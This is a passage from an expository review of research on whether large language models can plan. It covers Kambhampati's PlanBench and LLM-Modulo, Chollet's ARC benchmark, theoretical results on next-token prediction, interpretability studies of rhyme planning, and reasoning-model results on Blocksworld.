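If the model accepts correct and faulty plans equally often (t = f), this equals g, and checking has no effect. With g = 34%, t = 80% and f = 20%, the result is 67%, so an imperfect checker can double the success rate. With t = 50% and f = 70%, it falls to 27%, because the model accepts faulty plans more often than correct ones. Kambhampati cites two 2023 studies from his group in which self-checking made results worse.

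The second step is the weak point, because it assumes what the obfuscation test was meant to show. A model that writes out the state after each action and compares it with the next action's preconditions is checking the plan, however it learned to do so. The third step also allows exceptions. The LLM-Modulo paper says that models might give useful criticism if their training included "corrections data", and that developers could in principle train a model to verify plans, though without a guarantee of correctness. The argument is therefore about how developers trained the models of the time, and does not show that a language model can never check its own work.

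### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati did not conclude that language models were useless for planning. He thought they were good at suggesting plans and needed something else to test them. His group called this arrangement LLM-Modulo. It works as a loop:

1. The model receives the problem and proposes a plan.
2. The model, or another program, translates the plan into the form that each checker requires.
3. A set of checkers, which the paper calls critics, examines the plan. Hard critics test correctness, for example whether every precondition holds or the trip stays within budget. Soft critics judge matters such as style, and may themselves be language models.
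4. If a hard critic rejects the plan, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt. This may say only that the plan is wrong, or it may list every error and suggest repairs.
5. The loop ends when all the hard critics approve, or when it reaches a limit on the number of attempts.

In the formula above, a sound verifier has t = 1 and f = 0, so every plan that leaves the loop is correct according to the verifier's description of the world. If that description omits a locked door, an approved plan may still fail. The verifier also cannot make the model propose a good plan.

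People help write the description of the domain and clarify the request, but they take no part in the loop itself. Kambhampati worried about the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its questioners. A person who knows the right answer and keeps telling a model to try again may be doing the planning without noticing.

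The group tried the loop on problems that GPT-4 had failed, 50 from each domain, using the plan validator VAL as the critic and allowing up to 15 rounds of feedback. GPT-4 solved 41 of the Blocksworld problems (82%) and 35 of the Logistics problems (70%). The successful Blocksworld runs needed fewer than four rounds on average. If those 50 problems were typical of its Blocksworld failures, GPT-4 with a validator would have solved about 88% of all Blocksworld problems, more than the people did unaided. On Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 solved only 5 of 50.

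The group also gave GPT-4's plans, correct or not, to LPG, a classical planner that can start from a draft and repair its faults. In Blocksworld, LPG needed an average of 8.9 search steps with GPT-4's draft, compared with 15.8 when it started from nothing, partly because about a third of the drafts were already valid. In the Mystery version, the draft gave no advantage (16.1 steps), so GPT-4's plans helped only when the names were familiar.

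These results leave some doubt about how much of the success was due to GPT-4 and how much to VAL. VAL reported errors, such as an unmet precondition, but not how to fix them. GPT-4 had to use each error report to produce a better plan, usually within a few attempts, which is at least part of what a planner does.

According to the paper, a classical planner may use orders of magnitude less computing power than LLM-Modulo when it can solve the whole problem. The loop is more useful when nobody can write a complete formal description of the problem, but separate programs or people can each check one aspect of a plan. The group's example was a set of travel requests in ordinary English. The best earlier methods using GPT-3.5 had satisfied 0.7% of them. LLM-Modulo raised that rate about sixfold within ten rounds, which would still leave around 96% of the requests unmet.

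### Objections at the time

The obfuscated puzzles are harder for people too. A commenter on *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a forum post from June 2024, found it "pretty notable how much harder the obfuscated problems would be for humans". Psychologists have long known that people reason better about familiar situations than about abstract symbols, and few would conclude from this that people cannot reason. The group's own study doesn't resolve this objection, because all 50 participants received the plain version rather than the obfuscated one about feasting and craving.

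So a drop in performance does not by itself show that a system lacks the ability to plan, but the size of this drop is stronger evidence. The puzzles had at most five blocks, the prompt stated all the rules, and a person could work through them with pencil and paper, as above. Even with chain of thought, which serves as something like scratch paper, GPT-4 solved only 9%.

Results in other domains were more mixed. *PDDL Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models* (Silver, Hariprasad and colleagues, 2022) tested Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on computer code, on 18 kinds of planning problem. Codex solved none of the Blocksworld problems. But given two small examples, it solved every problem in Gripper, where a robot carries balls between rooms, including one with 26 balls that required 77 actions. It still solved 98% when the researchers replaced all the names with random English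 words, and it cannot have found those renamed plans in its training data. However, a Gripper plan repeats the same few actions, so Codex only had to continue a pattern, which takes more than recall but does not require resolving conflicts between goals.

Silver and colleagues also invented a domain about getting dressed, after Codex had finished training. Codex solved 80% of these problems, but none when the names were replaced with random ones. This failure is weaker evidence of retrieval than GPT-4's failure on Mystery Blocksworld, because the prompts in this study did not state the rules, which left the names as the main clue to what each action did.

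The last objection was that PlanBench gave each model a single prompt and no tools, so GPT-4 could not run a validator, or write a small search program and use its output. Kambhampati's group chose this setup to find out what the model could do alone. In their view, a model that translates a puzzle into PDDL and hands it to a classical planner is only a translator. This is reasonable if the question is whether language models can plan, but the distinction doesn't matter to someone who just needs a valid plan.

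The group also tried other ways of prompting. *Chain of Thoughtlessness* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) examined whether worked examples could teach a model a procedure for stacking blocks, and the LLM-Modulo paper reports that the group found chain of thought largely ineffective. Researchers at Google DeepMind were more hopeful. Their paper *Exploring and Benchmarking the Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024) studied prompts with many examples and reported gains from further training.

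In 2022, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues said they were not claiming that language models could never reason about actions. The LLM-Modulo paper went further in 2024, arguing that a system that takes constant time per token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". That limit applies to each token, so a model that writes a long chain of thought has more time in total. The group's 2023 chain-of-thought test explored little of this possibility. Its example showed GPT-4 how to write down the state before and after each action and explain why the action was allowed, but not how to go back after finding that an action led nowhere.

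## Chollet's argument: skill at familiar tasks is not the ability to handle new ones

Kambhampati's puzzles came with their rules written out, but in Chollet's test the solver must infer each puzzle's rule from a few examples, and every puzzle is meant to have a different rule. Chollet published the test in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, with a definition of intelligence that explains why he thought most other tests measured the wrong thing.

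### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The full definition uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In outline, each task contributes:

skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

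Prior knowledge is whatever the system starts with, whether from evolution or a programmer. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the test departs from the practice. It is zero if the simplest program that fits the practice examples also handles the test. If one system needs a hundred times as much prior knowledge and experience as another to reach the same skill at the same tasks, it is a hundredth as intelligent by this formula, although a user who saw only the results could not tell the two apart.

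Chollet argues that a high score on a familiar task shows little about the ability to handle new ones, because developers can raise the score by building in knowledge or adding practice. IBM's engineers built chess knowledge into the computer Deep Blue. OpenAI trained a system on 45,000 years of play of the video game Dota 2, and it beat top human players. But within days of the public getting access, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. Chollet's extreme case is a lookup table that stores a good response for every situation it has met and, in a new situation, uses the response for the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game without getting better at anything else.

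People rightly infer a general ability to learn from a human chess champion's skill, because nobody is born knowing chess and the champion must have used that ability to learn it. A machine may have acquired the skill in another way. Chollet therefore argues that skill at a single task was never evidence of intelligence in a machine. He gives the same answer to the complaint that critics change their criteria for intelligence whenever a machine masters something.

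Chollet's definition does not settle what language models can do, because a model with enormous experience could score poorly on efficiency and still handle every task it is given. To predict that the models would fail, he needed an account of how they work.

### A store of small programs

Chollet's October 2023 essay *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* starts with word2vec, a system that Google researchers built in 2013. It represents each word as a list of numbers, so that words that often appear together have similar lists. The researchers found that they could do arithmetic with these lists. For example, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". The same step turns other male nouns into their female equivalents, so it works like a tiny program.

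Chollet suggested that a language model contains millions of much more complex programs of this kind, which it learned as a by-product of predicting text. A prompt works like a search query. In "rewrite this poem in the style of Shakespeare", the instruction locates a program, and the poem and "Shakespeare" are its inputs. Slightly different wording locates a neighbouring program. The model can also blend neighbouring programs, which lets it do things that appear nowhere in its training data, though some blends are useless or produce false statements. Chollet called this only a mental model, one of several that a user might find helpful.

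On this account, language models can do more than Kambhampati's approximate retrieval would allow, because a stored program can work on new inputs. This would also explain Codex's success at the renamed Gripper puzzles.

Chollet spelled out the prediction in June 2024, when he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*, that "reasoning" can mean two things. The first is recognising which stored program fits a problem, inserting the new numbers and running it. Chollet accepted that language models do this, and thought it explained why they scored about 95% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The second is assembling a new program from pieces of old ones when no stored program fits. Chollet thought language models were very poor at this. Their weights normally stay fixed while they answer, so they cannot learn a new program as they did in training. If neither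 a stored program nor a blend of similar ones fits the task, the model runs an unsuitable program and gets the task wrong. More training adds programs, but it cannot cover every possible task because there are endlessly many.

Chollet's example was the Caesar cipher, a code that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places. He said models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in examples online, but failed at nine. A system that had learned the general procedure could shift letters by nine places as easily as by three.

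Patel offered the counterexample of Google's Gemini 1.5 model, which could translate a language with fewer than 200 speakers after being given a grammar book and a dictionary for it. Chollet said he assumed that the model had found a suitable template in its training data. Like Kambhampati's view of further training, that reply could explain away almost any success. The prediction can be tested only on tasks for which the model cannot already have a program, and Chollet said he had built such a test.

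### Grids with a hidden rule

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of 1,000 tasks. Originally, 400 were public training tasks, 400 were harder public evaluation tasks, and Chollet kept the other 200 private. Each task usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver then receives a new input grid and must produce the matching output, including its height and width. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet originally allowed three attempts, and later contests allowed two.

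The tasks require no language or facts about the world. They rely on what developmental psychologists call core knowledge: an understanding that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals, the ability to count and compare small numbers, and basic geometry such as symmetry. Children have this knowledge by about age four. Neither developers nor their systems have seen the private tasks, so nobody can solve them in advance and write the answers into a program.

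Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, describe one of the simplest tasks, in which the solver recolours grey shapes according to their size. A version of it could go like this:

1. The first input has three grey bars on a black background. From left to right, they are two, three and four cells long. In the output they are green, red and blue. The colour could depend on either position or length.
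2. In the second input, a four-cell bar is on the left and a two-cell bar on the right. The output shows them in blue and green. If position decided the colour, the left bar would be green, so length must decide it.
3. The test input has a three-cell bar above two two-cell bars. The correct output has one red bar and two green ones in the same places, with everything else black.

The solver only has to count to four and see that touching cells form an object. A language model may well have programs for counting and for changing colours. The puzzle tests whether it can combine them into a rule it has seen only in these examples.

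People find most of the tasks easy. Two early testers scored 97% and 98% on the private set. Chollet told Patel that average people scored about 85%. Those people were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and Patel doubted that they were typical. The test's makers later acknowledged that they had no official human score for the hidden tasks.

### Scores up to mid-2024

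Most of the early results come from *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), a report on a contest that offered more than a million dollars in prizes. The GPT-4 result is from Xu and colleagues. The "semi-private" tasks are unpublished, but the organisers have sent them to companies' models for testing.

| System | Year | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Public evaluation | 0% |
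| Best contest entry (program search) | 2020 | Private | 20% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Public training (easier) | 20% |
| Best contest entry | 2023 | Private | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 2024 | Semi-private | 4.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Semi-private | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | Semi-private | 14% |

Chollet's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) summarises this period as four years of progress from 0% to 5%. This slightly understates the progress, because it leaves out Claude 3.5 Sonnet and compares scores on two different sets of tasks. On the public evaluation tasks, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4o 9% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 21%. But those tasks had been on the internet for years, so the models may have seen them in training.

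Even 14% was below the score of the 2020 winner, which used no language model. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), that program came first among 913 teams by trying combinations of hand-written grid operations until one reproduced the examples. GPT-4 solved 13 of 50 of the easiest tasks, but Xu and colleagues found that it gave correct reasoning for only three of those 13.

Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, add that developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score stayed around 34%. This is weaker evidence against scale than it seems, because the best scores came from contest entries, which had to run on a single modest chip without internet access, and this excluded the largest models. The scores of models prompted directly are a better guide to the effect of scale, and they rose slowly.

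### What Chollet thought would solve it

Chollet did not expect larger models alone to solve the test. A neural network, he told Patel, is a curve fitted to data, so it needs many closely packed examples and is reliable only near them. Program search, by contrast, can find a rule from one or two examples, but the number of programs it has to try grows very quickly with program length. With 100 basic operations, there are 10 billion sequences of five.

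He therefore proposed combining the two. A search program would build candidate rules step by step, and a neural network would suggest the most promising next step and estimate which half-built rules were worth continuing. If the network narrowed the choice to five operations at each step, there would be only 3,125 five-step sequences to try. For the recolouring puzzle, a suitable program would find the groups of touching cells, count the cells in each and assign the matching colour.

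Ryan Greenblatt soon showed that a rough version of this worked. He had GPT-4o write thousands of short Python programs for each task, ran them on the example grids and selected those that gave the right outputs. This solved 43% of the semi-private tasks, compared with 5% for GPT-4o alone. As in Kambhampati's LLM-Modulo, the model suggested answers and ordinary software checked them.

The best contest entry of 2023, by Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman, used a small language model trained on millions of generated puzzles, then trained a little more on the examples in each test puzzle before it answered. Without this last step, Chollet said, such a model would score 1% or 2%. He regarded the extra training as a form of program synthesis, because it assembled the model's existing pieces into a program for the task at hand. So he was objecting mainly to models that stay fixed while they work, rather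 than to writing one token at a time. In the same interview, though, he said that a fitted curve is "intrinsically limited" to generalising close to its data, which sounds like a claim of principle.

Chollet allowed any system to use a code interpreter, but he considered it cheating to train on so many generated puzzles that some would match the hidden ones. He doubted that a language model would reach 80% on the test within a year. If one did so without training that anticipated the test, he said, it would "quite possibly" be on the way to general intelligence. More broadly, he wanted to see many cases of a model adapting to something truly new.

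Patel said that his friends in the field expected reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning to supply the missing ability. Chollet thought this was the hard part but called it an empirical question. Developers now train reasoning models essentially this way, and *PotARCin* (2026) notes that these models have nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1.

### Seeing the puzzle and solving it

A person sees an ARC grid as a picture, but GPT-4 received it as rows of characters. If 0 stands for black and 5 for grey, a horizontal bar of three grey cells might appear as 05550. Turned upright, the same bar becomes 05000 05000 05000, with four zeros between one 5 and the next. Xu and colleagues rotated some tasks and found that GPT-4 did much worse when the objects were vertical. When a separate program listed the objects for it, GPT-4 solved 23 of the 50 easy tasks instead of 13. It still failed the other 27,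 although an older search program with only 15 operations had solved them all. Difficulty identifying objects therefore explains only part of GPT-4's failure.

Giving models pictures did not help at first. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could not correctly copy any of the sampled grids from an image into numbers.

Chollet had already answered this objection when Patel raised it. He said that the grids are small and that a model trained on some of the tasks can solve slight variations of them, so it can read the format. But this shows only that a model can learn to read puzzles like those it was trained on, and it may still misread the objects in an unfamiliar one.

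Later research strengthened the objection. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had models describe each image in words before looking for a rule, which improved their results substantially. They attributed about 80% of failures to mistakes in perception. But they used three similar sets of puzzles rather than ARC-AGI-1, and they classified each failure by its earliest mistake, so if a model misread the grid and would also have missed the rule, they counted only the misreading. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) got 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1 with an image-processing network trained only on ARC data. This supports the view that vision matters, but the network also trained on each test puzzle before answering, which is the kind of adaptation Chollet said was missing.

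### From puzzles to general ability

A solver that sees the grids perfectly might still fail because it is bad at this type of puzzle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the test may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzles instead of general intelligence. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), which is written as a dialogue, one speaker questions the definition itself, accepting that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubting that it covers everything people mean by the word.

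Passing the test is also ambiguous evidence of general intelligence. Together, the entries in the 2020 contest solved 49% of the private tasks, mostly by brute-force search, which nobody regards as general intelligence. Chollet had warned in 2019 that such shortcuts might exist. He also wrote that nobody had established whether ARC scores predict performance at anything else, and called his hopes for the test "highly speculative".

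Patel asked Chollet when a manager would notice that a newly hired programmer was a language model. "Probably on the first day," Chollet replied, because programmers constantly face new problems. But he also said that memorisation could automate almost any job that did not change. How well a low ARC score predicts a model's usefulness therefore depends on how much of the work is new in the way the puzzles are, and Chollet had no measurement of that.

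## The opposing case: a next-token predictor can learn to plan

LeCun, Kambhampati and Chollet inferred limits on language models from how developers train them or how they produce text. Their opponents answered that next-token prediction is only a task, and that a network may learn any method that performs it well, including planning. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people are predictors in the same sense, because their brains predict what they will sense next. If the opponents are right, the claim that language models in principle cannot plan is false, regardless of what the models of 2023 could do.

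### Predicting people who plan

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) explain in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that if an expert answers every planning problem with a valid plan, some next-token predictor must reproduce those answers exactly, because the probability of any text is a product of next-token probabilities. Writing one token at a time therefore doesn't rule out any pattern of output. But such a predictor might not fit into a network of practical size, and training might never find it.

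Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Anyone with a calculator can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model has to factor the product to predict the primes. Similarly, a model has to anticipate results that scientists only had to report. A model will also better predict the text of someone carrying out a plan if it can work out the plan, which is a reason to expect training to favor models that can plan.

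Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist at OpenAI, used the example of a detective novel. On the last page, the detective is about to name the murderer. To predict the name reliably, a model must have followed the clues.

The pseudonymous writer janus had earlier described such models as simulators. In this view, the model has no goal of its own, but it can generate a character who has one, and the character's text may contain real plans. Yudkowsky rejected the label because he thought that working out who is writing and what they will write next takes more intelligence than playing the part. Both agree that the prediction task can require more than human ability.

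Commenters on Yudkowsky's post objected that he had described the training task and then drawn conclusions about the trained model. A network can also reduce its errors in easier ways than following the plot. With eight equally likely suspects, knowing the murderer improves the prediction by three bits (log₂ 8) at one point in a novel of perhaps 100,000 words. Grammar, topic and style help with almost every word. Training therefore rewards following the plot, but only slightly, and a small network may never learn to do it.

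### What written steps add

Yudkowsky also noted that GPT-4 has to predict, in a limited number of serial steps, text that people spent hours writing. The steps are limited because the transformer, the network design behind most language models, passes text through a fixed number of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before.

A model might be given the order of five numbered cups and a long list of instructions, each swapping two of them. If it has to give the final order immediately, it cannot follow the swaps one at a time when there are more swaps than layers. It can use fewer layers by combining swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, but a long enough list should still be too long for any fixed number of layers. If the model instead writes down the order after every swap, each new line depends only on the previous line and one instruction.

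Feng and colleagues proved a result of this kind in 2023 for arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, a transformer with a fixed number of layers would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem to give the answers directly. They also proved, without relying on the conjecture, that a transformer of constant size can solve these problems by writing out the derivation.

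Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that the problems an idealised transformer can solve depend on how many steps it may write. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length, it gains little. If the number grows in proportion to the length, it can imitate any machine with a fixed, finite memory, which is enough for the cups. If the number grows polynomially, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

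Blocksworld, Kambhampati's block-stacking puzzle, is one of those problems if any valid plan will do. A planner can put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up, which takes at most four actions per block. So it is mathematically possible for a system that writes one token at a time to solve every Blocksworld puzzle, and every Mystery Blocksworld puzzle too, since only the names differ. Some other puzzles need far longer plans. The Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, but a classical planner also has to write out all those moves.

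These theorems confirm that the constant-time limit Kambhampati pointed to applies to a single token but not to a long chain of thought. They do not rebut LeCun's argument about compounding errors, because they assume the model carries out every step correctly.

They also do not show how a model would learn the steps. In 2023, Malach proved that even a very simple next-token predictor can learn any function that a computer can calculate efficiently, if its training examples include the intermediate steps. Ordinary text often leaves these steps out. A mathematics book prints the finished proof without the author's failed attempts, and a timetable does not record how someone resolved the clashes.

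### A rhyme chosen in advance

In chain of thought, a model plans in written text. It could also plan internally, by choosing a later word and writing towards it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found evidence of this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's small models. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise the second line and choose a rhyme only at the last word.

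The internal numbers of a language model are hard to interpret because a single neuron takes part in many unrelated computations. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate parts of the first using 30 million "features". Only a few features are active at any moment, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. The researchers traced which features had contributed to the word "rabbit", and found this sequence:

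1. At the end of the first line, the word "it" activated features for rhyming sounds.
2. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, those features activated others for "rabbit" and "habit".
3. In the middle of the second line, the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like".
4. At the end of the line, the "rabbit" features raised the probability of "rabbit" itself.

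Because the second network is only an approximation, the researchers tested this account by changing the features in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit". The new line no longer contained the comparison, so the change had affected the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. They also suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green" taken from another poem, which affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.

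They then added "green" or "rabbit" to a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". Normally the model continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line doesn't rhyme, but its mention of a meadow leads naturally to "green".

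Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have improvised, or their method may have missed the plan. They estimated that the method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The successful examples still show that a model trained to predict the next token can choose a word several tokens ahead and prepare for it. Planning a rhyme is much easier than Blocksworld, however, because almost any sentence can be steered towards the word "rabbit", and no word in it rules out a later word the way a badly placed block can rule out a later move.

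### How widespread hidden planning is

Finding information about a future word inside a model is weak evidence of planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that can only count 0, 2, 4, 6. An observer could predict the model's output far in advance, although the model plans nothing. Hanna and Ameisen therefore count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a future word causes it both to produce that word and to write a context that suits it.

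The choice between "a" and "an" provides a simple test of planning. In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the model has to write "an" before "accountant", so it needs to have already selected the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested this on models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a", the more common article. The largest usually chose correctly, and disabling its features for the coming noun made it choose "an" less often. Planning on this task improved with size alone, which is some evidence against the claim about scale.

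Couplets gave less clear results. Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme in their larger models by altering features at the end of the first line, but the new second line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original line had. The models mostly began the second line without preparing for its ending, then took the rhyme from the first line near the end.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a more favourable conclusion after testing 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Changing a model's internal state at one token near the end of the first line changed both the rhyme in the second line and the words leading up to it. In one example, the ending changed from "where true joy will sing" to "bathed in a golden light". They also removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. It produced the intended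 rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the line contained clues to it.

The disagreement is partly about what the experiment changes. If researchers alter the model's representation of the word "wing", they may have changed only the word it rhymes with, not a plan for the next line. To distinguish the two, *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) also replaced the model's internal state at the line break with one from a couplet with another rhyme. Google's Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme up to 63% of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B hardly changed, even though the coming rhyme was detectable in their internal states at that point. These two models took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line. Size alone therefore does not explain which models set up a separate plan.

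A single model may also plan on some tasks and not on others. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit" and showed no sign of having planned the rhyme. But it did plan in some programming tasks, such as sorting a list by the second item in each entry, which has index 1 in Python. The model was already preparing for that "1" when it wrote the comma after the list's name. When the researchers suppressed the features for "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its tests.

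Evidence for longer plans is weaker. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models write 2,000 stories and recorded their internal states. A simple classifier could use these states to predict something about the type of event at least four events ahead, such as whether a relationship would change. But it was significantly better than classifiers that used only the text so far only when predicting the next event. It may have predicted later events only because stories are somewhat predictable.

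### An easy problem that training makes hard

Some of the researchers most impressed by GPT-4 also thought it planned badly. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published in March 2023, described the model as an early and incomplete form of general intelligence, but devoted a section to failures that the researchers linked to writing one token at a time. They asked for a poem whose last line repeated the words of the first in reverse order, with both lines grammatical. GPT-4's first line was "I heard his voice across the crowd", so its last was "Crowd the across voice his heard I". To succeed, it would have had to take the last line into account when choosing the first.

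GPT-4 also got only 58% of sums such as 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 right when it had to answer immediately. When Bubeck and colleagues told it to write out the steps, it got about 90% right with numbers up to 200. This supports the theorems on chain of thought, but writing out steps does not help with the poem unless the model drafts the ending first. Bubeck and colleagues suggested that further progress might require going beyond next-word prediction.

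Bachmann and Nagarajan thought that such criticisms confused how a model writes with how it learns. LeCun's formula describes a model that has learned to predict each token well but makes errors when writing. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a small planning problem in which the model never learns to predict well.

The problem uses a graph, a set of numbered points joined by arrows. Several separate arms lead out from a central point. For example:

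- 7 → 22 → 41 → 16
- 7 → 5 → 68 → 30
- 7 → 90 → 13 → 54

The model receives the nine arrows in random order, along with the start (7) and the goal (30). It must write the path 7, 5, 68, 30. Working forwards, it would have to explore all three arms before choosing the first step. Working backwards is easier because only one arrow leads to 30, only one to 68 and only one to 5.

During ordinary training, the model predicts each token given the correct earlier tokens, even if it would have written different ones. This is called teacher-forcing. To predict 68, the model is given "7, 5" and only has to find the arrow that starts at 5. It can predict 30 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan called this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that took its answers from its questioner.

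The shortcut fails only at the first step, because three arrows start at 7. Once the model has learned the shortcut, only the error on that first token can still train it to look ahead. Predicting the token requires a chain of backward lookups, and a chain with one wrong link does no better than guessing, so training doesn't reward a partial solution. If there were ten possible operations for each of five links, training would have to find one combination out of 100,000 with no signal that it was getting closer.

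Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a network with a different design, on 200,000 graphs. The transformers included a version of GPT-2 already trained on ordinary text. The networks learned the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they picked the right arm about as often as chance, or 20% of the time with five arms. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, even if it led away from the goal.

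Two changes helped. The first replaced the earlier answer tokens with meaningless placeholders during training, so the model had to work out the whole path from the graph. The model then solved some of the easier graphs, but in most cases it could not learn even the training examples. The second change had the model write the path backwards, from 30 to 7. Each step then required only a single lookup, and even small transformers with no previous training learned the task.

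The backward version still uses next-token training, and the model writes one token at a time. A model could therefore write the path backwards as a chain of thought and then copy it out in the right order. So the failure depends on what comes before the answer in the training text, and it does not support the claim that writing token by token makes planning impossible. Bachmann and Nagarajan themselves suggested training on intermediate steps, though they doubted that anyone could supply them for loosely defined tasks such as writing a novel.

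Later research supports this reading. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to how training proceeds under the next-token objective, since a transformer can learn the task under a slightly different objective. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that a model trained to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear got perfect results on graphs with five arms of length five, while a model trained to predict the next four tokens did not. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) reports that standard next-token models can discover hidden planning strategies, up to a limited number of steps, when the training signal depends only on the outcome and allows no shortcuts.

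Reinforcement learning also removes teacher forcing, so a model that picks the wrong arm receives no reward. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained this way may be under more pressure to plan, but they did not test this.

### What the theory leaves to experiment

The mathematics refutes the claim that no system producing text token by token could plan, because such a system can exist for Blocksworld and needs only a chain of thought of reasonable length. The rhyming experiments also show that ordinary training can produce a little planning even without a chain of thought. Neither result shows whether a particular model can solve a ten-block puzzle, how often it will make mistakes, or whether it will detect them.

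Only tests can answer those questions, and the graph problem shows how to design them. Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks scored perfectly on 200,000 examples without learning anything about choosing a path. New graphs of the same shape revealed this, but only because the researchers knew exactly what was in the training data. Outsiders rarely know this for commercial models, so they need freshly generated problems and a program that checks every step.

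## Can language models now produce valid plans?

Since 2024, researchers have given reasoning models newly generated planning problems and used software to check every step of the answers. By 2026, the best models could solve about as many of these problems as leading classical planners, even when the names in the problems were scrambled. But the models still failed at some much smaller puzzles and cost far more to run than the planners, and their plans were not guaranteed to work.

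### o1 on PlanBench

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Within a week, Valmeekam and colleagues had tested it on PlanBench's 600 Blocksworld problems, which need plans of 2 to 16 steps. The best ordinary language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had solved 62.6% of them. o1-preview solved almost all of them, but did much worse on harder versions:

| Test | Problems | Correct |
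|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 600 | 97.8% |
| The same problems with misleading names | 600 | 52.8% |
| The same problems with random names | 600 | 37.3% |
| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks | 110 | 23.6% |
| Blocksworld with impossible goals | 100 | 27% |

Ordinary models had failed on nearly all the disguised problems, and GPT-4 reached only 10% even when the prompt explained how to translate the misleading names back into plain ones. Valmeekam and colleagues had made up the random names for this test, so o1-preview's 37.3% is hard to attribute to retrieval. They accepted this, describing earlier models as approximate retrievers and o1 as an approximate reasoner. Still, o1-preview clearly did much better with familiar names.

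The larger problems needed at least 20 steps, and most of those that o1-preview solved needed fewer than 28. The length of its reasoning levelled off as problems got harder, so the group suspected that OpenAI had capped it in the preview version. Such a cap may have caused some of the failures.

The group made each goal impossible by adding a requirement that contradicted the others, such as red on blue when the goal already had blue on red. o1-preview correctly labelled 27 of these 100 problems impossible. It gave an empty plan for 19 and a full but necessarily wrong plan for the other 54. With random names, it also labelled 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible.

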